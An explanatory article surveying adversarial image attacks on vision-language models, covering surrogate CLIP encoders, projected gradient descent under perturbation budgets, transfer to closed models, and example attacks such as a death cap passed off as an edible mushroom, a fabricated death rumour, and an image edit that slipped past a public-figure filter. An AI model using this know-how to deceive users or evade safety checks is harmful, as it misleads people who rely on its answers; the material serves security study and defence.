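# Limits of adversarial image attacks on vision-language models: source, target, prompt and perturbation size

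## How an altered image makes a model see something else

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make an AI model misread it. A person still sees the original scene, perhaps with some faint extra texture, but the model's output describes something else. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a tutorial for developers, traces this kind of attack to a 2014 paper in which small pixel changes made an image classifier label several unrelated pictures as ostriches.

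Those early classifiers could only pick from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model takes an image and text together and answers in text, and sometimes in images. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way, and many papers call such systems multimodal large language models, or MLLMs. Because the answer can be any sentence, a misreading can lead to a wrong name, a wrong safety verdict or a wrong recommendation, but it often doesn't show up in the answer. Whether an alteration works depends on the original picture, what the attacker wants it to pass for, the accompanying question and how large a change the attacker allows.

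### From pixels to numbers

The language model in such a system works on lists of numbers, so the system must first turn the picture into numbers. Most current systems use the design that *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes. An image encoder converts the picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A small connector translates the embedding into the language model's format, and the language model then processes the picture and text as one sequence.

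In the largest model described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the encoder cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and passes on at most 1,120 vectors. The language model receives these vectors instead of the pixels. The encoder has 550 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the language model has roughly 30 billion. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the encoder determines what visual information the language model can use. An attacker who controls the encoder's output therefore controls the visual information available to the rest of the system.

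Embeddings are useful because training arranges them by meaning. Two photographs of dogs on a beach end up close together even if few of their pixels match. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both embeddings. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of entries.

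### CLIP, the public stand-in

CLIP models map pictures and texts to vectors in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying texts. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine similarity between each picture and its own text and lowered it between mismatched pictures and texts. After training, the vector for a photograph of a lighthouse lies close to the vector for "a photo of a lighthouse", so an attacker can alter a picture to move its vector toward that of a phrase as easily as toward that of another picture.

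OpenAI released the code and trained weights for its CLIP models, so anyone can run them and compute exactly how each pixel affects the embedding. Outsiders can't do this with a closed commercial model. An attacker therefore computes the alteration on a public model, called the surrogate, and sends the altered image to the closed model, called the victim. The alteration is said to transfer if it also works on the victim.

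Attacks are much easier with full access to the model. In the NVIDIA tutorial, the attacker targets an open model using a photograph of a red traffic light and a fixed prompt asking whether to stop or go. The attacker can see the model's internal score for each possible answer and optimise the image directly for the word "go". "Stop" still scored higher at the fourth step, but "go" scored higher by the eighth, and the run ended after twenty. With a closed model, the attacker doesn't have these scores and can only change the image's embedding on the surrogate, hoping that its embedding in the victim's encoder changes in a similar way.

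An alteration computed on one model can mislead another partly because their image encoders are similar. The encoder in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL starts from public checkpoints of SigLIP 2, a close relative of CLIP, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The encoder in its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, first went through CLIP-style training, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The evidence for closed models is indirect because their makers do not publish the designs. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues misled products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI with alterations computed only on public CLIP models.

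The researchers also offer a possible reason why the alterations transfer between models. Starting from random pixels, they optimised an image to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". A figure resembling Musk with a cigarette became visible in the noise, along with fragments of the words, and Grok 4.2 turned the result into a realistic picture of Musk smoking. They think the alteration contains something of the target concept itself, which any encoder that represents images in a similar way can detect. A single image is weak evidence for a general mechanism, but the explanation is consistent with the transfer they observed.

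Let g be the direction in which small pixel changes raise the similarity to the target on the surrogate, and h the same direction on the victim. A small step along g changes the victim's similarity in proportion to the product g · h, so it helps on both models if g and h point roughly the same way and does nothing to the victim if they are perpendicular. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) applies this reasoning to attacks that break the match between pictures and texts, and identifies the main obstacle as the part of g that is specific to the surrogate.

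Attackers therefore use several surrogates at once, so that the models' quirks partly cancel out. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines three CLIP models that cut pictures into patches of different sizes, because small patches capture fine detail and large ones overall structure. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also uses three CLIP variants, and its refinement of the gradient does not bring the same gain with only one. However, a high score on the surrogates does not guarantee success on the victim models. Of the matching methods that Li and colleagues compared, the one that brought the altered picture closest to the target on the surrogates had the lowest success on the victims, because it had fitted the surrogates too closely. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented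 Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) still describes targeted transfer attacks as having limited effect on advanced closed models.

Two design trends could make the stand-in even less effective. Qwen3-VL feeds the language model features from three intermediate levels of its encoder as well as the final output, so matching the final embedding does not determine everything the language model receives. Some new models have no separate encoder. Gemma 4 12B, for example, sends patches of raw pixels into the language model through a single matrix multiplication. Harwath and colleagues found that its early layers still act like an encoder. The representation of a picture stayed almost the same up to about layer 12, whatever caption came with it. But these representations were weaker as general-purpose image features, averaging 58 points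 on a set of recognition and grouping tasks where SigLIP 2 reached 74. The experiments did not test attacks, so they do not show how well an alteration computed on CLIP would transfer to Gemma.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Call the source image s, the target t and the altered image x. The source is the picture that people will still see, and the target is the picture, person or phrase whose embedding the altered image should match. Let f₁ to fₖ be the k surrogate encoders. Zhang and colleagues state the problem in its standard form, which in plain notation reads:

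**Maximise** cos(f₁(x), f₁(t)) + … + cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(t))

**subject to** |xⱼ − sⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j

The first line adds up the cosine similarities between the altered image and the target over all the surrogates, so with three surrogates the sum is at most 3. The second line keeps every colour value of every pixel within ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget, of its original value. Neither line includes the victim or the question later asked about the picture.

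The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent, which changes the source image in many small steps. At each step, a program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value would increase the total similarity. Together, these directions are the gradient. The program moves every value a little in the direction that increases the similarity, then resets any value that is more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted number, which is the "projection". It then computes a new gradient from the altered image and repeats the step, 15,000 times in the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The program also varies the image at random during the process, for example by cropping and resizing it, so that the alteration does not depend on exact pixel positions. The method is called "descent" because programmers usually minimise an error, which here is the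 similarity with a minus sign.

### What ε allows

A digital photograph normally stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Papers write the budget as a fraction of 255. Take a pixel whose red value is 120:

| Budget ε | Permitted red values | Largest change as a share of the full scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 116 to 124 | 1.6% |
| 8/255 | 112 to 128 | 3.1% |
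| 16/255 | 104 to 136 | 6.3% |
| 32/255 | 88 to 152 | 12.5% |

The budget limits how far each colour value may move, but the attacker may change every value in the picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Li and colleagues used, has 150,528 of them. Neighbouring pixels can also move in opposite directions. At 32/255, two adjacent pixels that both had a red value of 120 may end up at 88 and 152, a difference of 64 where there was none, which can show as grain in a smooth patch of sky or skin. So ε is mathematically convenient but only a rough guide to what people notice. Zhang and colleagues worked mostly at 8/255 and raised the budget to 32/255 for pictures of medicine boxes with prominent lettering.

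### Source, target and prompt

Suppose an attacker wants a model to mistake a photograph of person A for one of person B. The photograph of A is the source. The target might be a photograph of B or B's name. The prompt is the question or request sent to the model with the altered picture, such as "Who is this?" Sometimes the attacker writes the prompt, and sometimes an unsuspecting user does, for instance someone who finds the picture on social media and asks a chatbot about it.

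The target image and the prompt both affect the outcome. A CLIP embedding covers the whole scene, including clothing, pose and background, because CLIP learned from captions about all sorts of things. Moving the embedding of A's picture towards that of a photograph of B in a dark suit on a stage may therefore bring over the suit and the stage more readily than the face. In a model with a separate image encoder, the picture's embedding is the same whatever the prompt, but the answer draws on different parts of it depending on the question. The answer to "Who is this?" depends on identity, while "Is this person indoors?" may get the same answer for A's picture and B's.

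Researchers count success in two ways. Targeted success means that the victim reports the target: it names B. Untargeted success means that it no longer reports the true content, whatever it says instead, so any answer that fails to name A will do. In the example, the possible outcomes line up as follows:

| Answer to "Who is this?" | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| The model names B | Yes | Yes |
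| The model names someone else | No | Yes |
| The model names no one and describes "a man in a suit" or a blurred picture | No | Yes |
| The model still names A | No | No |
| The model declines to identify anyone | No | Needs separate treatment |

Untargeted success is always at least as common as targeted success when both are measured on the same set of answers, and it is often far more common. Answers that identify nothing specific account for a good part of the gap. When Li and colleagues examined failed attacks by three earlier methods on three commercial models, between 6% and 76% of the responses, depending on the method and the model, were vague and used words such as "blurry" or "abstract". In those cases, the alteration disrupted the model's reading of the image but did not produce the answer the attacker wanted.

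Anthropic states in its documentation that Claude will refuse to name people in images, and the AWS documentation page *Image understanding limitations* sets the same rule for the Amazon Nova models. If every answer that fails to name the person shown counts as untargeted success, these refusals are included by mistake, because the model would also have refused with the unaltered photograph. Zhang and colleagues left GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of their experiment with ten public figures for this reason. Models also misname people in ordinary photographs, so a wrong name shows the effect of the alteration only if the model names the person correctly in the unaltered photograph.

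### A faithful answer about the wrong picture

Most public discussion of attacks on chatbots concerns jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model processes. Attackers can use images for both. The attack described here needs neither. If it succeeds, the model follows its rules and the user's request, but accurately describes B while the user is looking at A. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a model to refuse harmful requests does not defend against this attack, because the model detects nothing harmful.

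The US standards institute NIST makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It uses "evasion" for attacks that alter an input to change a model's output, and lists them under predictive AI, which includes image classifiers. It lists prompt injection under generative AI. Adversarial images for vision-language models don't fit neatly into either category, because they use evasion methods against generative models.

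## What theory says such attacks can and cannot achieve

Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker, which they call the perception oracle, for whom the optimisation in the previous section works perfectly, so that a model processes the altered picture exactly as if it were the target. They use this imagined attacker to work out what such an attack could achieve.

### The perception oracle

The oracle picks a source image, which people see, and a target image, which the model perceives instead. In some settings it also writes the prompt. It has no limit on perturbation size and doesn't need a surrogate model. The model responds as it normally would to the target image.

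An attack succeeds if an honest answer about the target serves the attacker's purpose and the source looks right to whoever reads the exchange. In one of the researchers' examples, a post on X recommends foraged mushrooms and shows a death cap, which is deadly. Grok identifies it as an edible oyster mushroom, so it confirms the recommendation when another user asks.

A real attack tries to make the model treat the source as the target, so it can at best equal the oracle, where that substitution is guaranteed. If no target would lead an honest model to give the answer the attacker wants, then no alteration that works by swapping one perceived picture for another will produce that answer, even with a larger perturbation or a better surrogate. This follows from the definitions alone.

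The bound assumes that the model is honest, and a model that invents facts about ordinary photographs may give answers that no honest model would. The bound also assumes that every part of the system perceives the same thing, and image editing breaks that assumption. Google's Nano Banana Pro refuses to edit pictures of public figures, but it accepted a photograph of Elon Musk that Zhang and colleagues had altered to match an AI-generated face. A system that perceived only the target would have drawn a stranger, but in most of the similar cases the researchers inspected, the new picture showed the real public figure. They suspect that the safety check relies on the embedding while the image generator works from the visible content. Their framework treats the generator as another observer of the source.

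### A death rumour and two questions

Suppose an attacker wants Grok, which can look up current news, to spread a rumour that Musk has died. The source is a headline announcing the death of a famous billionaire, and the target is a photograph of Musk.

The attack fails if the question is "Who died today?" Grok sees a portrait, but it finds no report that Musk has died and rejects the claim. Changing the target wouldn't help, because no picture can make "Elon Musk died today" an honest answer from a model that can check the news.

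The attack works if the question is "Who is it?", because that question is vague enough to make sense for both pictures. Grok names Musk, which is the correct answer for the portrait. Readers see the name beneath a headline about a dead billionaire and conclude that Musk has died, although Grok never states that anyone has died.

So some attacks work only if the attacker writes the prompt. If a user asked "Is it true that he died?" instead, the trick would fail. An attacker who doesn't control the prompt has to guess the question and find a target that gives a useful answer to it. This is easy for the mushrooms, since nearly everyone will ask whether they are safe to eat. It is much harder if users might ask about anything in the picture, or if the answer depends on facts outside it.

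In an early experiment, the damage from an attack depended on the question even after the image encoder had failed. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested alterations aimed at the main object in each picture. In the most damaging test on the open model LLaVA, the image encoder's accuracy fell from 89% to 0.15%. LLaVA's accuracy on questions about the pictures fell less, from 78% to 45%. The damage was greatest when the question concerned the attacked object.

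### Why jailbreak images transferred so poorly

Unlike the oracle, a real attacker has to deal with transfer. Images that cause a model to misread them have transferred better than images that jailbreak it.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran a large early test of whether image jailbreaks transfer between models. They used more than 40 open models, mostly from the Prismatic suite, which combines different image encoders and language models. For each attack, they optimised one image to raise the probability of harmful answers to a set of harmful requests. The image always jailbroke the model it was optimised on within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. In three attacks, they optimised an image on a group of eight models,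 and each image worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

In the 2024 experiments, attacks transferred only between models that the researchers called "highly similar". When models shared the same starting weights and differed only in some extra training data, the harmfulness score on the new models rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight models very similar to the target at once raised the target's score almost to the maximum, but even this failed when the target had been trained in two stages instead of one. The researchers had no precise definition of "highly similar" and did not claim that transferable image jailbreaks were impossible. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since reported strong transfer between models, so the 2024 failures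 reflect the methods used then rather than a fundamental limit.

Plain matching on public CLIP models was enough to mislead commercial products, so the contrast still needs explaining. Zhang and colleagues suggest that misreading attacks transfer because they target low-level perceptual representations that different architectures share. They also offer a rather different explanation, that an alteration contains something of the target concept itself. The experiments don't show which is correct.

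### Data space and representation space

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) claim that attacks in data space, which change a model's input, can transfer to another model. They claim that attacks in representation space, which change the numbers inside the model, generally don't transfer unless the two models arrange their internal numbers in a similar way.

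They prove this for a very simple network. It turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and its output is w · φ(x), where w is a fixed list of weights. A data-space attack adds a small change δ to the input:

w · φ(x + δ)

A representation-space attack adds δ one step later:

w · (φ(x) + δ)

Another network can compute the same function with a different internal representation. It replaces φ(x) with Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and uses the weights Qᵀw to compensate. Both networks give the same output for every input, so a data-space attack harms them equally. A representation-space attack that adds δ shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These shifts are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w.

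If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the strongest attack on the first network pushes the other network's output in the wrong direction half the time. The average size of its effect on the other network is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first. With H = 1,000, that is 2.5%, and the chance of keeping even a fifth of the original effect is below one in a hundred million.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the proof doesn't establish what happens in them. To test this, they trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the pixels transferred between the classifiers, but changes to the internal representations mostly didn't. They also jailbroke language models by feeding in 80 optimised vectors instead of words. These jailbreaks rarely worked on independently developed models but did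 work across 13 versions of one Llama model. The average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 within that family and below 0.05 between independent models.

The researchers argue that altering a picture is closer to changing the language model's internal representations directly than to an attack in data space, because the language model's data is text. They found no two vision-language models whose representations of the same pictures were similar just after the connector. When they bypassed the encoder and connector and optimised the vectors entering the language model, the jailbreaks did transfer. This suggests that the connector is what prevents transfer, at least in models of this design. They did not test models that process images and text together from the first layer.

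The same argument doesn't rule out attacks with embedding-matched pictures, because the attacker only needs the altered picture's embedding to be close to the target's, wherever a given model places the target. Rotating both embeddings doesn't change their cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, and it is still 0.96 after a quarter turn takes them to (−4, 3) and (−3, 4). If the victim's encoder were just a rotated copy of the surrogate's, the altered picture would match the target equally well on both. The victim's connector was trained on that encoder's output, so it would pass on something close to the target.

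A jailbreak usually has no ordinary picture to imitate. It has to make the language model more likely to produce words it was trained to avoid, and its effect depends on the exact numbers the language model receives. This would reconcile the two sets of results, but it is inferred from the simple network. The vision-language experiments by Gupta and colleagues concerned jailbreaks, and real encoders are not rotated copies of each other.

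### How alike are the encoders?

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two encoders are while ignoring rotations. Take the same 1,000 pictures and run them through both models. For each model, subtract the average representation and then draw up a table of how strongly every picture resembles every other. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. If X and Y hold the centred representations, with one row per picture, the formula is

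CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A score of 1 means that both models arrange the pictures in the same pattern, and 0 means that the patterns have nothing in common. The two models can use lists of different lengths.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, applied this measure to 1,000 captioned photographs. They compared the last five layers of two surrogates, CLIP B/16 and the much larger CLIP G/14, and two open victim models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. Within one encoder, layers close to the output were often very similar, with scores above 0.9. CLIP's image and text encoders matched across several late layers, and some earlier pairs matched at least as well as the final pair. Most importantly for transfer, surrogates and victims were more alike at some earlier layers than at their final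 ones, as with CLIP G/14 and InternVL-3.5.

Most attacks match only the final layer, because that is where CLIP's training compares pictures with texts. Nie and colleagues argue that this encourages alterations that suit how one particular surrogate makes that comparison. If earlier layers have more in common with the victim, an attack that ignores them transfers less well than it could. The CKA scores alone can't prove this, since two encoders may represent ordinary photographs similarly and still respond differently to tiny pixel changes. The attack experiments support it: adding late image layers to the method, with nothing else changed, raised average success on six commercial models from 60.7% to 71.2%. Four of the six models are closed, so outsiders can't see their layers or run the CKA comparison on them.

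### One vector for a whole scene

An attack that matches a single embedding may also fail to transfer details such as a face, because one vector represents the whole scene. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance* that an attacker who matches only this vector can't change a car while leaving the street around it unchanged.

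The encoder also produces a vector for each patch of the picture, and newer attacks use these. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compares mixtures of whole-picture and patch vectors. Matching only a whole-picture vector from an intermediate layer was enough in most cases, although its average success rate of 86.75% was the lowest. The best mixture, weighted towards selected patches, reached 93.75%.

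*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* gives a theorem on matching parts of pictures. The attack sorts the patches of the altered and target pictures into ten clusters each, then looks for the pairing of clusters that gives the closest overall match. According to the theorem, one small step based on this pairing brings the victim model closer to the target than a step that pairs every cluster in one picture equally with every cluster in the other.

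The assumptions are demanding. Every cluster must have one true counterpart in the target, and that counterpart must score higher on the surrogate than all others by a sufficient margin. In the experiments' settings, this margin must exceed about 0.26 in cosine similarity, even if everything else is ideal. Pulling a pair together must also help on the victim if the pair is true, but not if it is false.

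These conditions fit poorly with the rest of the paper, which introduces a looser form of pairing because some clusters have no reliable counterpart. The theorem covers only the strict form. It also compares two ways of matching parts with each other, so the claim that matching parts beats matching the whole rests on experiments.

Some adversarial images allow fine control. Cao and colleagues work with a type of connector that extracts 32 separate vectors from a picture. They steer the vectors related to the target and keep the unrelated ones near their original values. The victim model answered more questions about the rest of the picture correctly with this constraint than without it.

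### Is a phrase as good a target as a picture?

CLIP places pictures and texts in one space, so an attacker could match the embedding of either. But *Fill the Gap* (Role, Meyer and Amblard, 2025) describes a clear separation between the two kinds of embedding, known as the modality gap. A picture's embedding normally lies among those of other pictures, even when a caption describes the picture perfectly.

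In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of target by altering images to match either a random caption or a picture generated from that caption. On one CLIP surrogate, the generated pictures had an average similarity of 0.313 to their captions. Images altered to match those pictures scored about the same, at 0.302. Images altered to match the captions directly scored 0.570, far higher than the pictures generated to show the scene.

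That advantage disappeared on the victims. The table gives the similarity between each victim's answer and the target caption, averaged over several text encoders:

| Victim | Unaltered picture | Matched to the caption | Matched to a generated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

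The image target did better than the text target every time, although neither attack achieved much on Img2Prompt and LLaVA. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting to the surrogate. The modality gap could explain how this happens. Matching a text may move the picture's embedding into a region where no ordinary picture lies, and another model may extract little meaning from such a picture. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

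Later work makes text targets look more useful. A phrase can express an idea that no single photograph shows. Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the Moon landing, to match the words "fake news", and asked six models whether the events were real. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 100% of answers called the events fake. Text can also support an image target. When Nie and colleagues removed the captions from their method, average success fell from 81.4% to 64.2%. Neither experiment compares a phrase alone with a picture alone, so it is unclear whether the 2023 ranking still holds for current commercial models.

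## Controlled experiments on open models: which images and which questions

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can repeat an attack thousands of times, changing only the source image or only the question. The large experiments that varied the source image used classifiers with fixed lists of labels, while those that varied the question used vision-language models from 2023, which are much weaker than current commercial products.

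### Some pictures are much easier to attack

Studies of image classifiers usually draw a random sample of correctly labelled pictures from ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and treat them all as equally suitable for attack. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, using the 19,025 pictures that seven classifiers all labelled correctly. Five were convolutional networks and two were vision transformers, the design behind many CLIP image encoders.

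They attacked every picture on each classifier using projected gradient descent, a version of it that carries momentum over from earlier steps, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that fools the classifier. No colour value could change by more than 38/255. They then showed each altered picture to the other six classifiers and counted any wrong label as a success, giving 42 pairs of surrogate and victim for each picture and method. Averaged over the three methods, 585 pictures transferred in fewer than 5 of the 42 pairs, and 1,743 in more than 25.

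To see how much this matters for published results, they measured the success rate on 10,000 random sets of 1,000 pictures each. For a given pair of models, the highest and lowest rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points.

That figure exaggerates the usual difference between samples, because it compares the two most extreme of 10,000. If about a third of all pictures transfer, the standard error for a sample of 1,000 is √(0.34 × 0.66 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points. Chance alone would then put the extremes of 10,000 samples about 11 points apart, while two ordinary samples would usually differ by only a point or two. Small samples are a bigger worry, because with 100 pictures the standard error is nearly 5 points. The tests by Zhang and colleagues, with eight historical photographs or ten public figures, are even less precise.

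Much larger differences appear when the pictures are not mixed at random. Ozbulak and colleagues sorted them by how nearly the classifier had chosen another label for the unaltered photograph. They divided the probability of the second most likely label by that of the most likely one. A picture with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 scores 0.8, and one with 0.90 and 0.05 scores 0.06. The table gives average transfer rates for projected gradient descent, with the lowest-scoring tenth of the pictures as the hardest and the highest-scoring tenth as the easiest:

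| Surrogate and victim | All pictures | Hardest tenth | Easiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L to AlexNet | 34.2% | 1.7% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 27.7% | 5.4% | 73.2% |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | 44.7% | 27.5% | 72.8% |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | 67.2% | 52.6% | 86.0% |

The gap is smallest when the surrogate and the victim are both vision transformers (ViTs). The easy pictures also needed smaller changes. For the first pair, the largest change to any colour value averaged about 13/255 for the easiest tenth of pictures and 31/255 for the hardest tenth.

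The choice of picture mattered less when the attack was stronger. With momentum, the success rates for the first pair were 80.6% on the hardest tenth of pictures and 98.9% on the easiest tenth. However, the attack with momentum changed the pictures far more overall, even though it kept to the same limit for each colour value.

### Fragile pictures

Classifiers can mislabel some pictures even without an adversarial attack. Ozbulak and colleagues altered the 19,025 pictures with two kinds of random noise and with what they call a change in contrast, which shifts every colour value by the same amount. All three changes stayed within 38/255. About half of the pictures (9,615) were then mislabelled by at least one classifier. The researchers call these pictures fragile, and adversarial images made from them transferred far more often than those made from the other half.

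Fragile pictures, whose labels change even under random noise, inflate the reported success of an attack. Suppose an attack changes the labels of 50 pictures out of 100, but random noise of the same size would have changed 30 of those 50. Then at most 20 of the changes are due to the computed perturbation.

However, a picture counted as fragile if even one of the seven classifiers failed on it, and the researchers tried many brightness levels and several rounds of fresh noise. Noise may not cause a failure on a fragile picture every time, so "about half" is a high estimate of how many pictures cause trouble in any one experiment. Excluding the pictures with the highest and lowest scores reduced the spread between random samples from 12.5 points to 7.6.

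Many of the wrong labels were also close to the right ones, such as one brown dog breed for another. Each of these errors counts as one untargeted success, the same as mistaking a dog for a bus.

A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, so researchers can't reuse the 9,615 pictures as a list of images to avoid, but they still need a control. Before counting an untargeted attack as a success, a researcher should add random noise of the same size to the same picture and ask the same question. Targeted attacks need this check less, because random noise will hardly ever make a model name one particular wrong person.

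### Predicting which picture will work

An attack's average success rate is a poor guide to whether it will work on a particular image. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes a test on handwritten digits in which the attacker knew the victim's design, training method and training data, and lacked only its parameter values. The researchers tried each altered digit on 100 victims trained in the same way as the surrogate. How often an altered digit transferred depended heavily on the digit it was made from, and they concluded that transfer should be measured separately for each adversarial image.

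An attacker can estimate it in advance. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, consider attackers who get only one try, for instance at an airport's face recognition gate. Their attacker computes the alteration on one surrogate and then tests it on three others that played no part in computing it. If pⱼ is the probability that test model j still gives to the true label, and there are m test models, the picture's score is

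S = [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₘ)] / m

If the three test models still assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to a picture's true label, the picture scores 0.4. A picture with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.8, so the attacker would use that one. The attacker can also use the score to choose between several alterations of one picture.

Levy and colleagues tried this with five classifier designs and four sets of images, including chest X-rays and road signs, with perturbations limited to 1/255 or 4/255. The attacker's models almost always differed in design from the victim model. Choosing images by score raised the success rate from about 20% for randomly chosen images to nearly the best that any ranking could achieve, and to 100% in some settings.

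Ranking pictures by a simpler predictor, either the surrogate's confidence in the unaltered photograph or how much random noise disturbed that confidence, helped in only 45 of 100 combinations of surrogate, victim and image set, and then only for the few top-ranked pictures. This seems to contradict Ozbulak and colleagues, who found a moderate correlation of about 0.6 between low confidence and transfer. Levy and colleagues point out that the earlier work used the victim's confidence, which an outside attacker can't observe.

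An average success rate can therefore understate or overstate an attacker's chances. An attacker who can use any convincing photograph of a death cap can alter a hundred of them, keep the one with the best score, and do much better than the average. But an attacker who needs one particular news photograph can only choose between alterations of it, and that photograph may be hard to attack.

Levy and colleagues tested classifiers and untargeted attacks, so their figures don't apply directly to vision-language models, but the principle probably does. An attacker could keep one public CLIP model out of the optimisation and use it to compare the finished pictures. Li and colleagues found that the closest match on the surrogates had the lowest success on commercial models, which suggests why the test model should be separate from the surrogates.

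### Why an image tuned for one question fails on another

When an attacker with full access to a model optimises a picture for a particular answer, as in the traffic light example, every gradient depends on the prompt. The resulting picture produces that answer with the prompt used in the optimisation, but it may not with other prompts.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*, examined why an attack that works with one question can fail with another. They took a picture of a cat that an attack had altered to produce the answer "dog", and converted the model's internal numbers at each position into the most likely words. Most of these words were still related to cats. The attack had changed one answer but left most of the model's internal representation of the picture as it was, so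 a different question could still produce an answer about a cat.

### The cross-prompt attack

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, set out to make one picture produce the same answer to every question. The obvious way is to optimise it for several prompts at once. Let L(x, q) be the loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the wanted answer to question q about picture x. With k prompts, the attacker looks for the altered picture x that minimises

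L(x, q₁) + … + L(x, qₖ)

Their cross-prompt attack adds an opponent. A language model turns the words of a prompt into lists of numbers, and the program is allowed to shift these numbers slightly by an amount d. It chooses d to make the wanted answer less likely, while it changes the picture to make the answer more likely:

**minimise over x, maximise over d:** L(x, q + d)

The program alternates between updating the picture and updating the prompt, with several picture updates for each prompt update, so the picture has to work against prompts that keep getting harder. The program then discards the shifts, and the tests use ordinary prompts. The shifted prompts were still closest to their original words but lay outside the area that real prompts cover, which may explain why the method works better than adding more questions.

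The victims were OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, all open models. The wanted answer was usually "unknown", because models rarely say it about a picture, and only an exact match counted as success. The budget was 16/255. The table shows results on OpenFlamingo, where the last two columns both used ten prompts:

| Request | One prompt | Ten prompts | Cross-prompt attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, such as whether there are people | 24% | 67% | 92% |
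| Questions written for the particular picture | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| Classification, often in one word | 21% | 64% | 70% |
| Captions | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| Average | 22% | 62% | 74% |

The type of request affected the results about as much as the attack method did. Captioning requests were the hardest to attack on this model, probably in part because an attack counted as successful only if the model replied to a request for a scene description with only the word "unknown". On BLIP-2, though, captioning requests were no harder to attack than the others.

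Adding prompts raised attack success only up to a point. On OpenFlamingo, average success with fixed prompts was 22% for one prompt, 56% for five, 62% for ten and 60% for a hundred. Success with the cross-prompt attack rose from 44% for one prompt to 77% for a hundred.

Average attack success rose from 45% to 74% when the perturbation size doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, but only to 75% at 32/255. The second doubling raised success on general questions from 92% to 98% but lowered it on classification from 70% to 59%.

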